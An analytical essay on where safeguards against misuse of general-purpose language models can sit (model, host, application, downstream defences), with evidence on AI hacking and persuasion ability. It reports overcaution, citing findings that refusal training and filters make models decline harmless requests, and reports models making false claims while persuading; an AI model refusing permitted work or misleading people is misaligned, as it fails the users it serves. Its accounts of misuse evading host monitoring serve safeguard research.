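# Where to place safeguards against misuse of general-purpose language models

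## What can be safeguarded, and by whom

A general-purpose language model is trained on a broad body of text, code and often images, and people can use it for many tasks its developers never listed in advance. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same model can draft a letter to a landlord, debug a script and explain how a vaccine works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas older systems specialised in one.

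Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In a malfunction, by contrast, the model makes an error or pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Misuse is hard to prevent largely because so much knowledge and skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that the information about pathogens that lets a model help with vaccines might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, separates abilities that are probably dangerous in themselves, such as deceiving users, from generic ones such as reading and writing, where the danger depends on the use.

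A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse less likely or less damaging. The Frontier Model Forum divides safeguards into technical and societal ones. AI developers and the firms that build on their models use technical safeguards to try to stop users from getting harmful help. Societal safeguards, such as checks on who may buy a dangerous material, operate outside the model and its immediate surroundings.

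### How a model comes to answer a request

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers train the resulting base model further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests.

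Hosting a model means running its trained weights on servers and letting people send requests to them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, distinguishes the developers of models from "inference providers", which host them, and "deployers", which serve models or applications to end users. One company can do all three. OpenAI trained the model GPT-5, hosts it, and sells ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. But a shop's customer-service chatbot may well run on a model that another company trained and hosts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can host it.

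### From the model to the victim

Suppose a fraudster wants an accounts clerk to pay a genuine invoice into the wrong bank account. He needs a polite email that appears to come from the supplier and announces new bank details. He asks a writing assistant sold by a small software firm for a short note telling a customer about a change of bank, the kind of note honest suppliers send every day.

The assistant adds its own standing instructions, which the fraudster does not see, and forwards the whole text to the company that hosts the model. The host may run the text through a classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or outputs in a forbidden category. The model writes the note, which goes back through the host and the assistant to the fraudster, who pastes it into an email. No AI company is involved after this point. The email still has to get past the mail provider's filter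 and the clerk, who may ring the supplier, and then the payment has to get past the bank.

A safeguard could sit at any of these stops, which fall into four locations.

| Location | Who controls it | What that party can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layer | The developer that trains the weights | The training data and the weights, but no actual user; in use, the model has only the text in front of it | Leave material out of the training data; train the model to refuse |
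| Deployment layer | The host, often also the developer | Requests and answers, an account's history, sometimes a verified identity | Block requests, suspend accounts, reserve some abilities for checked users |
| Application layer | The firm or organisation whose product uses the model | The product's purpose, its own customers, the records around a request | Narrow the product's tasks, add filters, require a person's approval |
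| Downstream defence | Mail providers, banks, software maintainers, DNA-synthesis companies, the target | The finished attack, but rarely the prompt behind it | Filter, patch, screen orders, confirm a payment |

The developer has the most power over a model but knows the least about how anyone will use it. It chooses the pre-training data months before a fraudster uses the model, and that choice affects fraudsters and honest users alike. Even when a request arrives, its wording doesn't show who wants the text or why, which is one reason some researchers deny that safety is a property of models.

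A host can monitor an account over time. The Frontier Model Forum describes how this can identify someone who is gathering weapons information piece by piece, even if no single prompt would trigger a filter. Monitoring can still miss a user who spreads the work over several accounts. In the fraud case, the request arrives under the software firm's account, so the host cannot tell the firm's customers apart unless the firm passes on a marker for each one. The firm has the fraudster's sign-up details and payment card, and may also have a record of him writing the same note in the name of nine different suppliers.

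Mail providers and banks never see the prompt, but they mostly do not need it. A sender's domain registered yesterday is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote the email, and so is a payment to an account that the supplier has never used. Downstream defences therefore also work against criminals who do not use AI. However, they protect only the places where they are installed, and a fraudster can try another firm.

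Safeguards are also easier to change in some locations than in others. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the tools of AI alignment could serve censors, compares the access and resources that each kind of control requires. Filtering pre-training data requires access to the developer's whole training pipeline, very high computing power and high expertise. Post-training requires access to the weights and moderate to high resources. Controls at the time of use require only access to the running system, and the paper rates them easy to modify. The paper is about misuse of these controls, but the ranking matters to defenders too. A host can revise a classifier without changing the model, whereas a developer that wants to change its pre-training data must train again from scratch. However, filtering pre-training data has the advantage that a model cannot produce information that was absent from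 pre-training unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in the prompt.

No party in the chain sees all of it. The bank may learn of the theft weeks later without knowing that a language model wrote the email, while the host has the prompt but never hears of the theft. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a general problem and say that developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms share so little information that it is hard to tell which risks are most likely or do the most damage.

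### Where the layered view came from

An early version of this map comes from research on propaganda. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) studies covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop where OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. The paper borrows the idea of a kill chain, a military term for the steps an attacker must complete, any of which a defender can try to break. A propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that will believe it. Countermeasures can therefore target how models are designed and built, how they are accessed,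 how content spreads, or how people form beliefs. For example, developers might build models that keep closer to the facts, providers might restrict use, social media platforms might require proof that a poster is a person, and institutions might teach media literacy.

Goldstein and colleagues judged each countermeasure on its technical feasibility, its social feasibility (whether the people who would have to act are able and willing to), its downside risk and its impact. Measures that do well on one criterion often do badly on another. Removing all AI-written text from the internet would stop AI-written propaganda completely but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less. Models that keep to the facts looked technically promising, but they would still write slanted accounts of true events, and their accuracy might make a propagandist more persuasive.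 Goldstein and colleagues were pessimistic in general about preventing misuse at the construction stage. The surest way is not to build large language models, which they thought extremely unlikely to happen. Most of the milder measures affect one developer's models at a time, so propagandists can switch to another's.

Of the study's fourteen example countermeasures, eight concern the building of models or access to them, and six concern the spread of content or its effect on readers. None would be carried out by a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, so the list leaves out the writing assistant in the fraud case. The omission is perhaps unsurprising, since the study dates from January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

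In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum made a similar classification of safeguards against biological weapons, sorting them by place and by function. By place, they are model-level, system-level or societal. By function, they limit what a model can do, shape how it responds, detect and interrupt harmful use, control access, or help other organisations defend themselves. Both schemes are useful because safeguards in the same place can work differently. Data filtering and refusal training both act on the weights, but filtering tries to keep dangerous knowledge out, while refusal training leaves it there and changes the answer. The scheme by place could be finer, since "system-level" covers both the deployment environment and the application, though a host and a product maker see different things and answer to different customers.

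Part of the brief's case for societal safeguards is that one company's careful controls will lose much of their value over time. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can build models of a given ability, and some will add no safeguards. Society then has to rely more on defences such as screening DNA orders. The argument seems sound for any harm that a merely adequate model can assist, but it is weaker while only a few hosted models are good enough.

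A more recent and narrower scheme appears in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, which the research organisation GovAI published in August 2026 in collaboration with the Safe AI Forum. It sorts current practice into five interventions on three levels. Post-training techniques and the filtering of pre-training data belong to the model level, while monitoring and access control belong to deployment. The fifth intervention, at the governance level, is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests what a model can do before its developer releases it. The results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards, but an evaluation does not block requests itself.

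This list leaves out the application and the target because the study examines what frontier developers do about extreme misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has much the same scope, covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both schemes are reasonable accounts of a developer's own duties, but they are not full lists of the options. They omit the mail filter, the clerk and the bank, which are most of the points at which the fraud could fail. The gap matters even for biological weapons, because an attacker must at some stage obtain physical materials, which AI developers do not control.

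Bengio and colleagues discuss downstream defences under the name of societal resilience. They sort measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help recovery from it, or help society adapt to the next one. Against cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps resist the attack, isolating infected systems helps absorb it, restoring from offline backups helps recovery, and incentives to report incidents help defenders adapt. Bengio and colleagues also warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-related harm.

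### The source of the ability and the cost of the safeguard

Where a safeguard belongs depends first on where a dangerous capability comes from. If a model can assist with some harm only because its training data included a particular set of documents, the developer can leave those documents out, and most users will never notice. But a diffuse capability rests on broad skills used in many tasks, so there is no single component or body of data to remove. Writing the fraudster's email seems to be such a capability, since it requires only a command of ordinary business prose. Goldstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if abilities suited to propaganda appear as a side effect of making models larger, then many AI projects carry high risk whatever their makers intend. The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that worrying capabilities can emerge from combinations of seemingly benign training data.

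The choice of location also depends on where a safeguard can limit the harm without burdening ordinary users more than they will tolerate. Safeguards at every location affect honest people, who usually far outnumber criminals there. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI survey of methods from the time of GPT-4, observed that training a model to decline dangerous requests also leads it to decline some harmless ones, and suggested that some safeguards of that period may not have been worth the burden on users. Filters also block some harmless requests (false positives), and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the false-positive rate may be high for legitimate scientific questions. A bank that telephones to confirm a new account number inconveniences only the people involved in that payment, whereas a model that refused to write about changes of bank details would inconvenience every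 supplier who had really changed banks.

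## Whether dangerous capabilities come from general skill or specific training

Some dangerous abilities have less obvious origins than the ability to write the fraudster's email. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The company at first gave access only to selected partners. Observers disagree about how the model became so good at hacking, and the answer affects whether a developer could have left the skill out.

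One explanation is that dangerous capabilities come from general skill. A model that writes better code, reasons for longer and recovers from its own mistakes will also be better at hacking, even if its developers didn't intend it. If so, scores on dangerous tasks should rise roughly in step with scores on harmless ones, and larger models should outperform smaller ones that had the same post-training.

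Dangerous capabilities can also come from targeted training, where the developer trains the model on the dangerous task itself or on something very close to it. Performance should then rise sharply in that domain and much less in others, and a smaller model given the same training should be able to catch up with a larger one.

A new result may also come from elicitation, which means finding a way to bring out an ability the model already had. Better tools, better instructions or more attempts can all do this. If elicitation explains the result, older models should do nearly as well with the same tools and budget.

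These explanations can all be partly true. Targeted training is particularly hard to distinguish from elicitation, because rewarding successful attacks may teach a model something new, or may only make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### Two accounts of one model's hacking

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of where the model's hacking ability came from: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws.

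Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

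Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows what went into the training, so its denial deserves considerable weight. But the denial is narrow, because a company could truthfully make it after training a model on thousands of debugging exercises, some of which happened to involve security flaws.

OpenAI had described the same kind of spillover four months earlier in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), which reports sharp jumps on professional hacking challenges with three successive models and attributes such jumps to the models' wider progress. But OpenAI had optimised all three for programming, so the results support transfer from programming skill more than a link with general intelligence.

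Some outside observers suspect that Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. They infer this without inside information.

Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, and it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. Carlini and colleagues rely on this in their testing. They use a standard tool to separate real memory errors from imaginary ones, and all 112 bugs they had reported to Firefox with Opus 4.6 were real. Practice material is plentiful because anyone can download a wide variety of open-source software. Anthropic already had isolated test environments for training models to program, and it regularly tested its models' hacking for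 safety reasons, so it could have turned those tests into training exercises with little extra work. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, but this model's existing programming skill would have let it succeed occasionally from the start, which is enough for it to learn.

So far the argument shows only that Anthropic could have cheaply trained Mythos specifically for hacking. The evidence that it did so is that the gains were uneven. They were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other fields. A larger pre-training run tends to bring broad, modest improvement, so a spike in one field suggests targeted training. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who similarly says that Mythos is "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports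 a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, which is compatible with Marcus's complaint because gains on many benchmarks need not extend to every field.

The unevenness is real but fairly weak evidence of specific training. Heavy training on ordinary programming would produce much the same pattern, with the largest gains in hacking because the two skills are closely related. A steady gain in general reliability can also look like a sudden new skill, because an attack that takes many steps fails if any one of them fails. If an attack needs 20 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the model will complete about 1% of its attempts. If its reliability rises to 95% a step, it will complete about 36%.

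The nearest thing to a public test of targeted training comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which describes the first model that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If direct training has a large effect of its own, the model's hacking scores should have risen more than its other scores.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Share of earlier failures removed |
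|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 31% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 37% |
| General computer use (OSWorld-Verified) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 43% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1% |

Hacking improved less than command-line work or general computer use, even after allowing for the fact that hacking scores had less room to rise. This favours general skill, though not decisively, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models and the hacking challenges require the solver to exploit flaws as well as identify them. A cleaner test would be to compare two copies of the same model, one trained with security exercises and one without, but only a developer could do that with a model of this size.

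The dispute matters less for how soon such abilities will spread than for whether a developer can avoid them without giving up a model that programs well. If the suspicion about direct training is right, other developers can build similar exercises for the models they already have. If Anthropic is right, other developers' models will gain these abilities as they improve at programming. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in May 2026 that models of this level would be widely available within six to twelve months, which fits either account.

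### What the benchmarks can separate

Claims about hacking often conflate finding flaws with developing exploits. Finding a flaw means spotting a weakness in a program, such as a place where it writes outside its allotted memory. Developing an exploit means turning a known weakness into something attackers can use, for example to run their own code on the victim's machine. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reaches a different conclusion about each skill.

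Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a statistical method adapted from its measure of general ability. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the finding that both models were ahead of the trend is more reliable than any estimate of the gap between them.

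We would expect targeted training to produce a jump of this kind. But the index covers only hacking, so it cannot show whether hacking was further ahead of its trend than other abilities were. If the model's general ability was also several months ahead of trend, general skill explains the result just as well.

A more suggestive observation from Epoch AI is that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before training finished, was about level with GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. The two checkpoints are presumably the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. Some part of the later training probably explains it, but that part could have been practice at hacking, programming or both.

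The benchmarks are more informative about elicitation. Cheng and colleagues report results on ExploitBench, which gives a model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes it. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, so the test isolates exploit development. All the models had the same supporting software and a limit of 300 turns, and all could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any. With private supporting software, one other model succeeded in two cases, so better tools evidently help but leave most of the gap.

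ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 flaws, gave a similar result. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 through the intended route and Opus 4.6 on 15. If Opus 4.6 had already had the ability but not used it, the same tools should have helped it succeed far more often. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts for that benchmark.

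Clever prompting does not explain much either. Carlini and colleagues gave the model little more than a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues could also rule out that the model was recalling published answers when it found flaws nobody had reported before.

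A model's performance on a cyberattack test depends partly on how much text it is allowed to process. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A test with a small token budget will therefore understate what a determined attacker could get from a model. But Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Opus 4.6 had the same budget, so the budget alone does not explain its lead. The simulated network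 had no active defenders, which limits what the result implies about real companies but does not affect the comparison between models.

The case for elicitation is stronger for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect more searching as well as a much better model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large search will find more than a small one whichever model is used. Carlini and colleagues describe a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which the run that found a 27-year-old bug cost under $50 but was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000.

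Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reports that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that the model's gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear, and that its advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That seems right, and it means that "hacking ability" comes from more than one source, even within a single model.

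### Persuasion

Evidence on hacking comes mostly from comparing finished models that differ in many ways. The evidence on persuasion is cleaner because researchers could change one thing at a time and measure the effect on people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one of 707 positions, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between people whom a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

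To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-weight models, ranging from very small to very large, the same post-training for ordinary conversation. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation added 1.83 points, as the general-skill explanation predicts. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's post-training must account for most of that difference, but the company keeps the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained for persuasion deliberately or produced it by accident.

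The later version of the paper sets the main effects against their baselines, which makes them easier to compare. These are the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues:

| Change | Gain in points | Persuasion without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training computation | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, companies' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
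| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

To choose replies automatically, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. With this method, a small Llama model that can run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched the older version of GPT-4o.

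Hackenburg and colleagues class this as post-training, and it does require training a separate model specifically for persuasion. But the weights of the model that writes the replies do not change. That model could already write the persuasive reply but did not produce it often enough, so the result looks at least as much like elicitation as training. When the researchers did change the weights, by training models to imitate some 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.26 points and could have been due to chance. They did not try reinforcement learning on persuasion, which might well do more.

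Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. Producing many relevant claims within seconds is a general skill of language models, which also makes them useful for tutoring or preparing a briefing.

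Many of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell further, but it did not become more persuasive. Training a model to make no false claims might therefore leave it about as persuasive.

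The participants were paid, and it is unclear whether people would sit through such conversations otherwise. This weakens the experiments as a guide to elections more than as evidence about causes, which is fairly clear. Model size helps, but in these experiments a good instruction or a reward model had a larger effect than ten times the computation would.

### Models built for biology

Evo 2, a biological sequence model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is far from general-purpose. It was trained on DNA instead of text, and it predicts and generates genetic sequences, so it would be no use to the fraudster or to a political campaigner. How dangerous such a model is depends heavily on which genomes it was trained on. Evo 2's developers therefore left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, and the finished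 model performs poorly on those viruses. In this case the dangerous ability has an identifiable source in the training data, and removing that data has little effect on anyone outside virology.

This contrast weakens if general-purpose models learn to do the same work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes tests on tasks for which specialised tools exist. The tests cover modelling and designing RNA sequences, predicting whether altered protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package their genetic cargo, and a hard version of ProteinGym, a benchmark about the effects of mutations on proteins. Anthropic lists the RNA and protein-shell tests among those relevant to novel biological weapons, so it evidently takes seriously the possibility that a general model could contribute to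 sequence design.

Anthropic reports that its model has leading scores on a wide range of benchmarks, including life-science research. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judges that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel ones, and says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that the model without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, meaning an improvement over what they could do with other tools.

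None of these judgements shows that general models match specialised ones, and the answer probably varies by task. A sequence model learns from far more raw genetic data, whereas a general model can read the literature, write analysis code and troubleshoot an experiment. A general model may not need to match a specialised one, because if it can operate software, it can run the specialised model as a tool. A person who could not have used Evo 2 alone may then be able to use it with the general model's help. Leaving viruses out of the specialised model's training data would still help in that case.

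General skill supplies the base for hacking and persuasion, and perhaps increasingly for biology. Once that base exists, targeted training can quickly raise ability in one domain. A developer that declines to train on cyberattacks forgoes that increase, but its model still has whatever hacking ability comes with good programming. Anyone else with a capable enough base model can add the missing training, or can leave the weights unchanged and select better among the model's answers, which made the small Llama model more persuasive.

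## How one skill serves many tasks

If dangerous abilities grow out of general skill, models that do well on ordinary tasks should usually do well on dangerous ones too. Researchers look for such links with a method from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who were good at one subject tended to be good at others, and he proposed that a single factor, g, contributed to performance in all of them. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not just their number. A model could in principle have a hundred unrelated abilities, and a developer could then remove one without affecting the rest.

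### The one-factor model

Studies of this kind treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Researchers first rescale the scores on each task so that the average across models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The simplest account of the results is then:

score on a task = loading × general ability + remainder

The loading, usually between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the task depends on general ability. The remainder covers everything particular to the task, such as special training data or luck.

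Suppose that fixing software has a loading of 0.9 and writing persuasive letters a loading of 0.8. If the remainders are unrelated to each other and to general ability, the two scores are correlated only through general ability, and their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between models that general ability explains, which is 81% for fixing software and 64% for writing letters. In practice, researchers observe the correlations and estimate the loadings that would best reproduce them.

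### How steady progress can look sudden

The one-factor model lets scores rise without limit, but a success rate has to stay between 0% and 100%. Item response theory, which exam designers use, handles this with an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. For a dangerous task with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the formula gives these results:

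| Ability θ | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first step adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success, while the step from 1 to 2 adds 46. A developer that tried the task 20 times with the weakest model would have an 87% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Three steps later, the model would succeed on most attempts, even though nothing unusual had happened in training.

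Easier tasks that draw on the same ability would give earlier warning, because a model starts to succeed at them sooner. Epoch AI uses this idea to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale of general ability, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to convert an index value into an expected score. The curves need some adjustment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that random guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

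### What the scores show

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, from summarising news articles to school mathematics. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). With so few models, the three-factor account fitted the data rather poorly, but a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same factors. The factors also correlated with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so a general ability could underlie all three.

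A general factor looked more dominant a year later. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 base models from 21 families. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most difference between models. The first component, close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the differences, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests a study includes, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflicting counts as a sign that such studies do not yet meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as a broad enough range of tests.

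Ruan and colleagues also tested whether seemingly sudden abilities come from steady progress. Within each family of models, every tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount. On some tasks where larger models had seemed to acquire an ability abruptly, performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict the larger models' results from those of small ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks of many steps with software tools. Programming skill contributed most to that prediction. Such methods could give warning of a dangerous ability, provided that the dangerous task depends on the same skills as the tests.

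*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so under the one-factor model any two of them should correlate at 0.58 or more. The paper criticizes the benchmarks on this basis, concluding that many measure the same thing. Some pairs of benchmarks are exceptions. Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks but only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects.

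Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

General ability leaves small differences between models unexplained, and these have a pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that ranked high on it were good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five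 were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

Epoch AI has since measured this pattern directly, with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160 (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's hacking index works the same way. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A company can apparently push one skill ahead of the others for years, and can also let a neglected skill catch up.

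### Why correlated skills may still be separable

High correlations across models do not prove that two skills are inseparable inside one model, because developers train on everything at once. Suppose that hacking and poetry depended on separate training data, and that every developer bought more of both each year. Newer models would be better than older ones at both, and the correlation would be close to 1. But if a developer stopped buying the hacking data, its models would be no worse at poetry.

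Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The worlds are even harder to tell apart when the models compared have widely spread release dates, because a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, whatever the tests have in common.

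Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI says. So is the money that developers spend on specialised training exercises, although these might also improve other skills. In an older example from Burnell and colleagues' data, reasoning improved far more than comprehension between the largest version of GPT-3 and a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, both listed at 175 billion parameters. The score on the comprehension factor rose from 0.69 to 1.21, while the score on the reasoning factor rose from −0.02 to 3.58. The later model had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people preferred, but the models may have differed in other ways too.

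Evidence for the deep world comes from distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. This is better evidence of transfer than any correlation, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. The distilled model may also have learned its biology in pre-training and gained only the reasoning to apply it from distillation.

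The truth probably lies between the two worlds and differs from one pair of skills to another. Programming and hacking clearly overlap. For other pairs, it would be useful to run the experiment Burnell and colleagues suggest, removing parts of a model or its training and giving each version the same tests.

### What offenders ask for

Company reports on banned accounts record which skills offenders actually use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had done.

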